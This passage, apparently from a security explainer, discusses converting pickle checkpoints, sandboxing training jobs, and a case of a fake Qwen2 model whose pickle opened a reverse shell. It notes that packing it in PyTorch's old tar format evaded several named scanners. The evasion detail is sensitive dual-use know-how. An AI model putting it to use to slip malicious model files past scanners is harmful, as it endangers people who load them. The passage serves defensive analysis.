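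The cluster could convert each checkpoint in isolation before the job restarts. For the earlier 980 GB checkpoint, writing the new copy would take about as long as reading the old one, so the conversion would take about 16 minutes on one machine, or about 15 seconds if 64 machines split the work equally. The cluster would also need space for the second copy. Converting on one machine would waste a lot of GPU time if every GPU sat idle until it finished, but the cluster could instead convert each checkpoint in the background soon after the job saves it.

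The programming is probably a bigger obstacle than the waiting time. Someone has to export everything that isn't a tensor, such as the learning rate and the position in the training data, and write code that rebuilds the training state from it. A team that has done this could save its checkpoints in that form from the start, without the pickle or the isolated conversion.

If a job has to keep loading pickles, its administrators can limit what the code can reach. They can block connections to the internet, give the job access only to its own folders, and keep long-lived passwords off its machines. Blocking internet connections would stop an ordinary reverse shell to an outside server. None of these measures would stop an insider's code from ruining the run or altering the next checkpoint, because the job needs permission to write checkpoints.

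### One attack against each defence

Scanning, signing and isolation can work very differently on the same file, as with the fake Qwen2 model from March 2026, which opened a reverse shell when someone loaded it.

The Hub's scanners didn't flag the malicious file in its first three days online. Ali and Case found that the attacker had packed the pickle in PyTorch's old tar format. In their tests, ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling all failed to detect a harmful pickle packed that way, but ModelAudit, another static scanner, detected it. ModelShield caught the attacker's file because loading it started a command shell that connected to an outside server. The tiny file would also have failed a simple size check, since the weights should have taken up about 300 MB.

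The attacker could have signed the model under the account's own name, and the model would have passed any check that accepted all valid signatures. A check that required Alibaba's signature would have rejected it, but would also reject genuine copies of Qwen2 that Alibaba hadn't signed.

In an isolated virtual machine, the harmful code would have run, but it couldn't have connected to the attacker's server. The user would then have found no Qwen2 weights to export.
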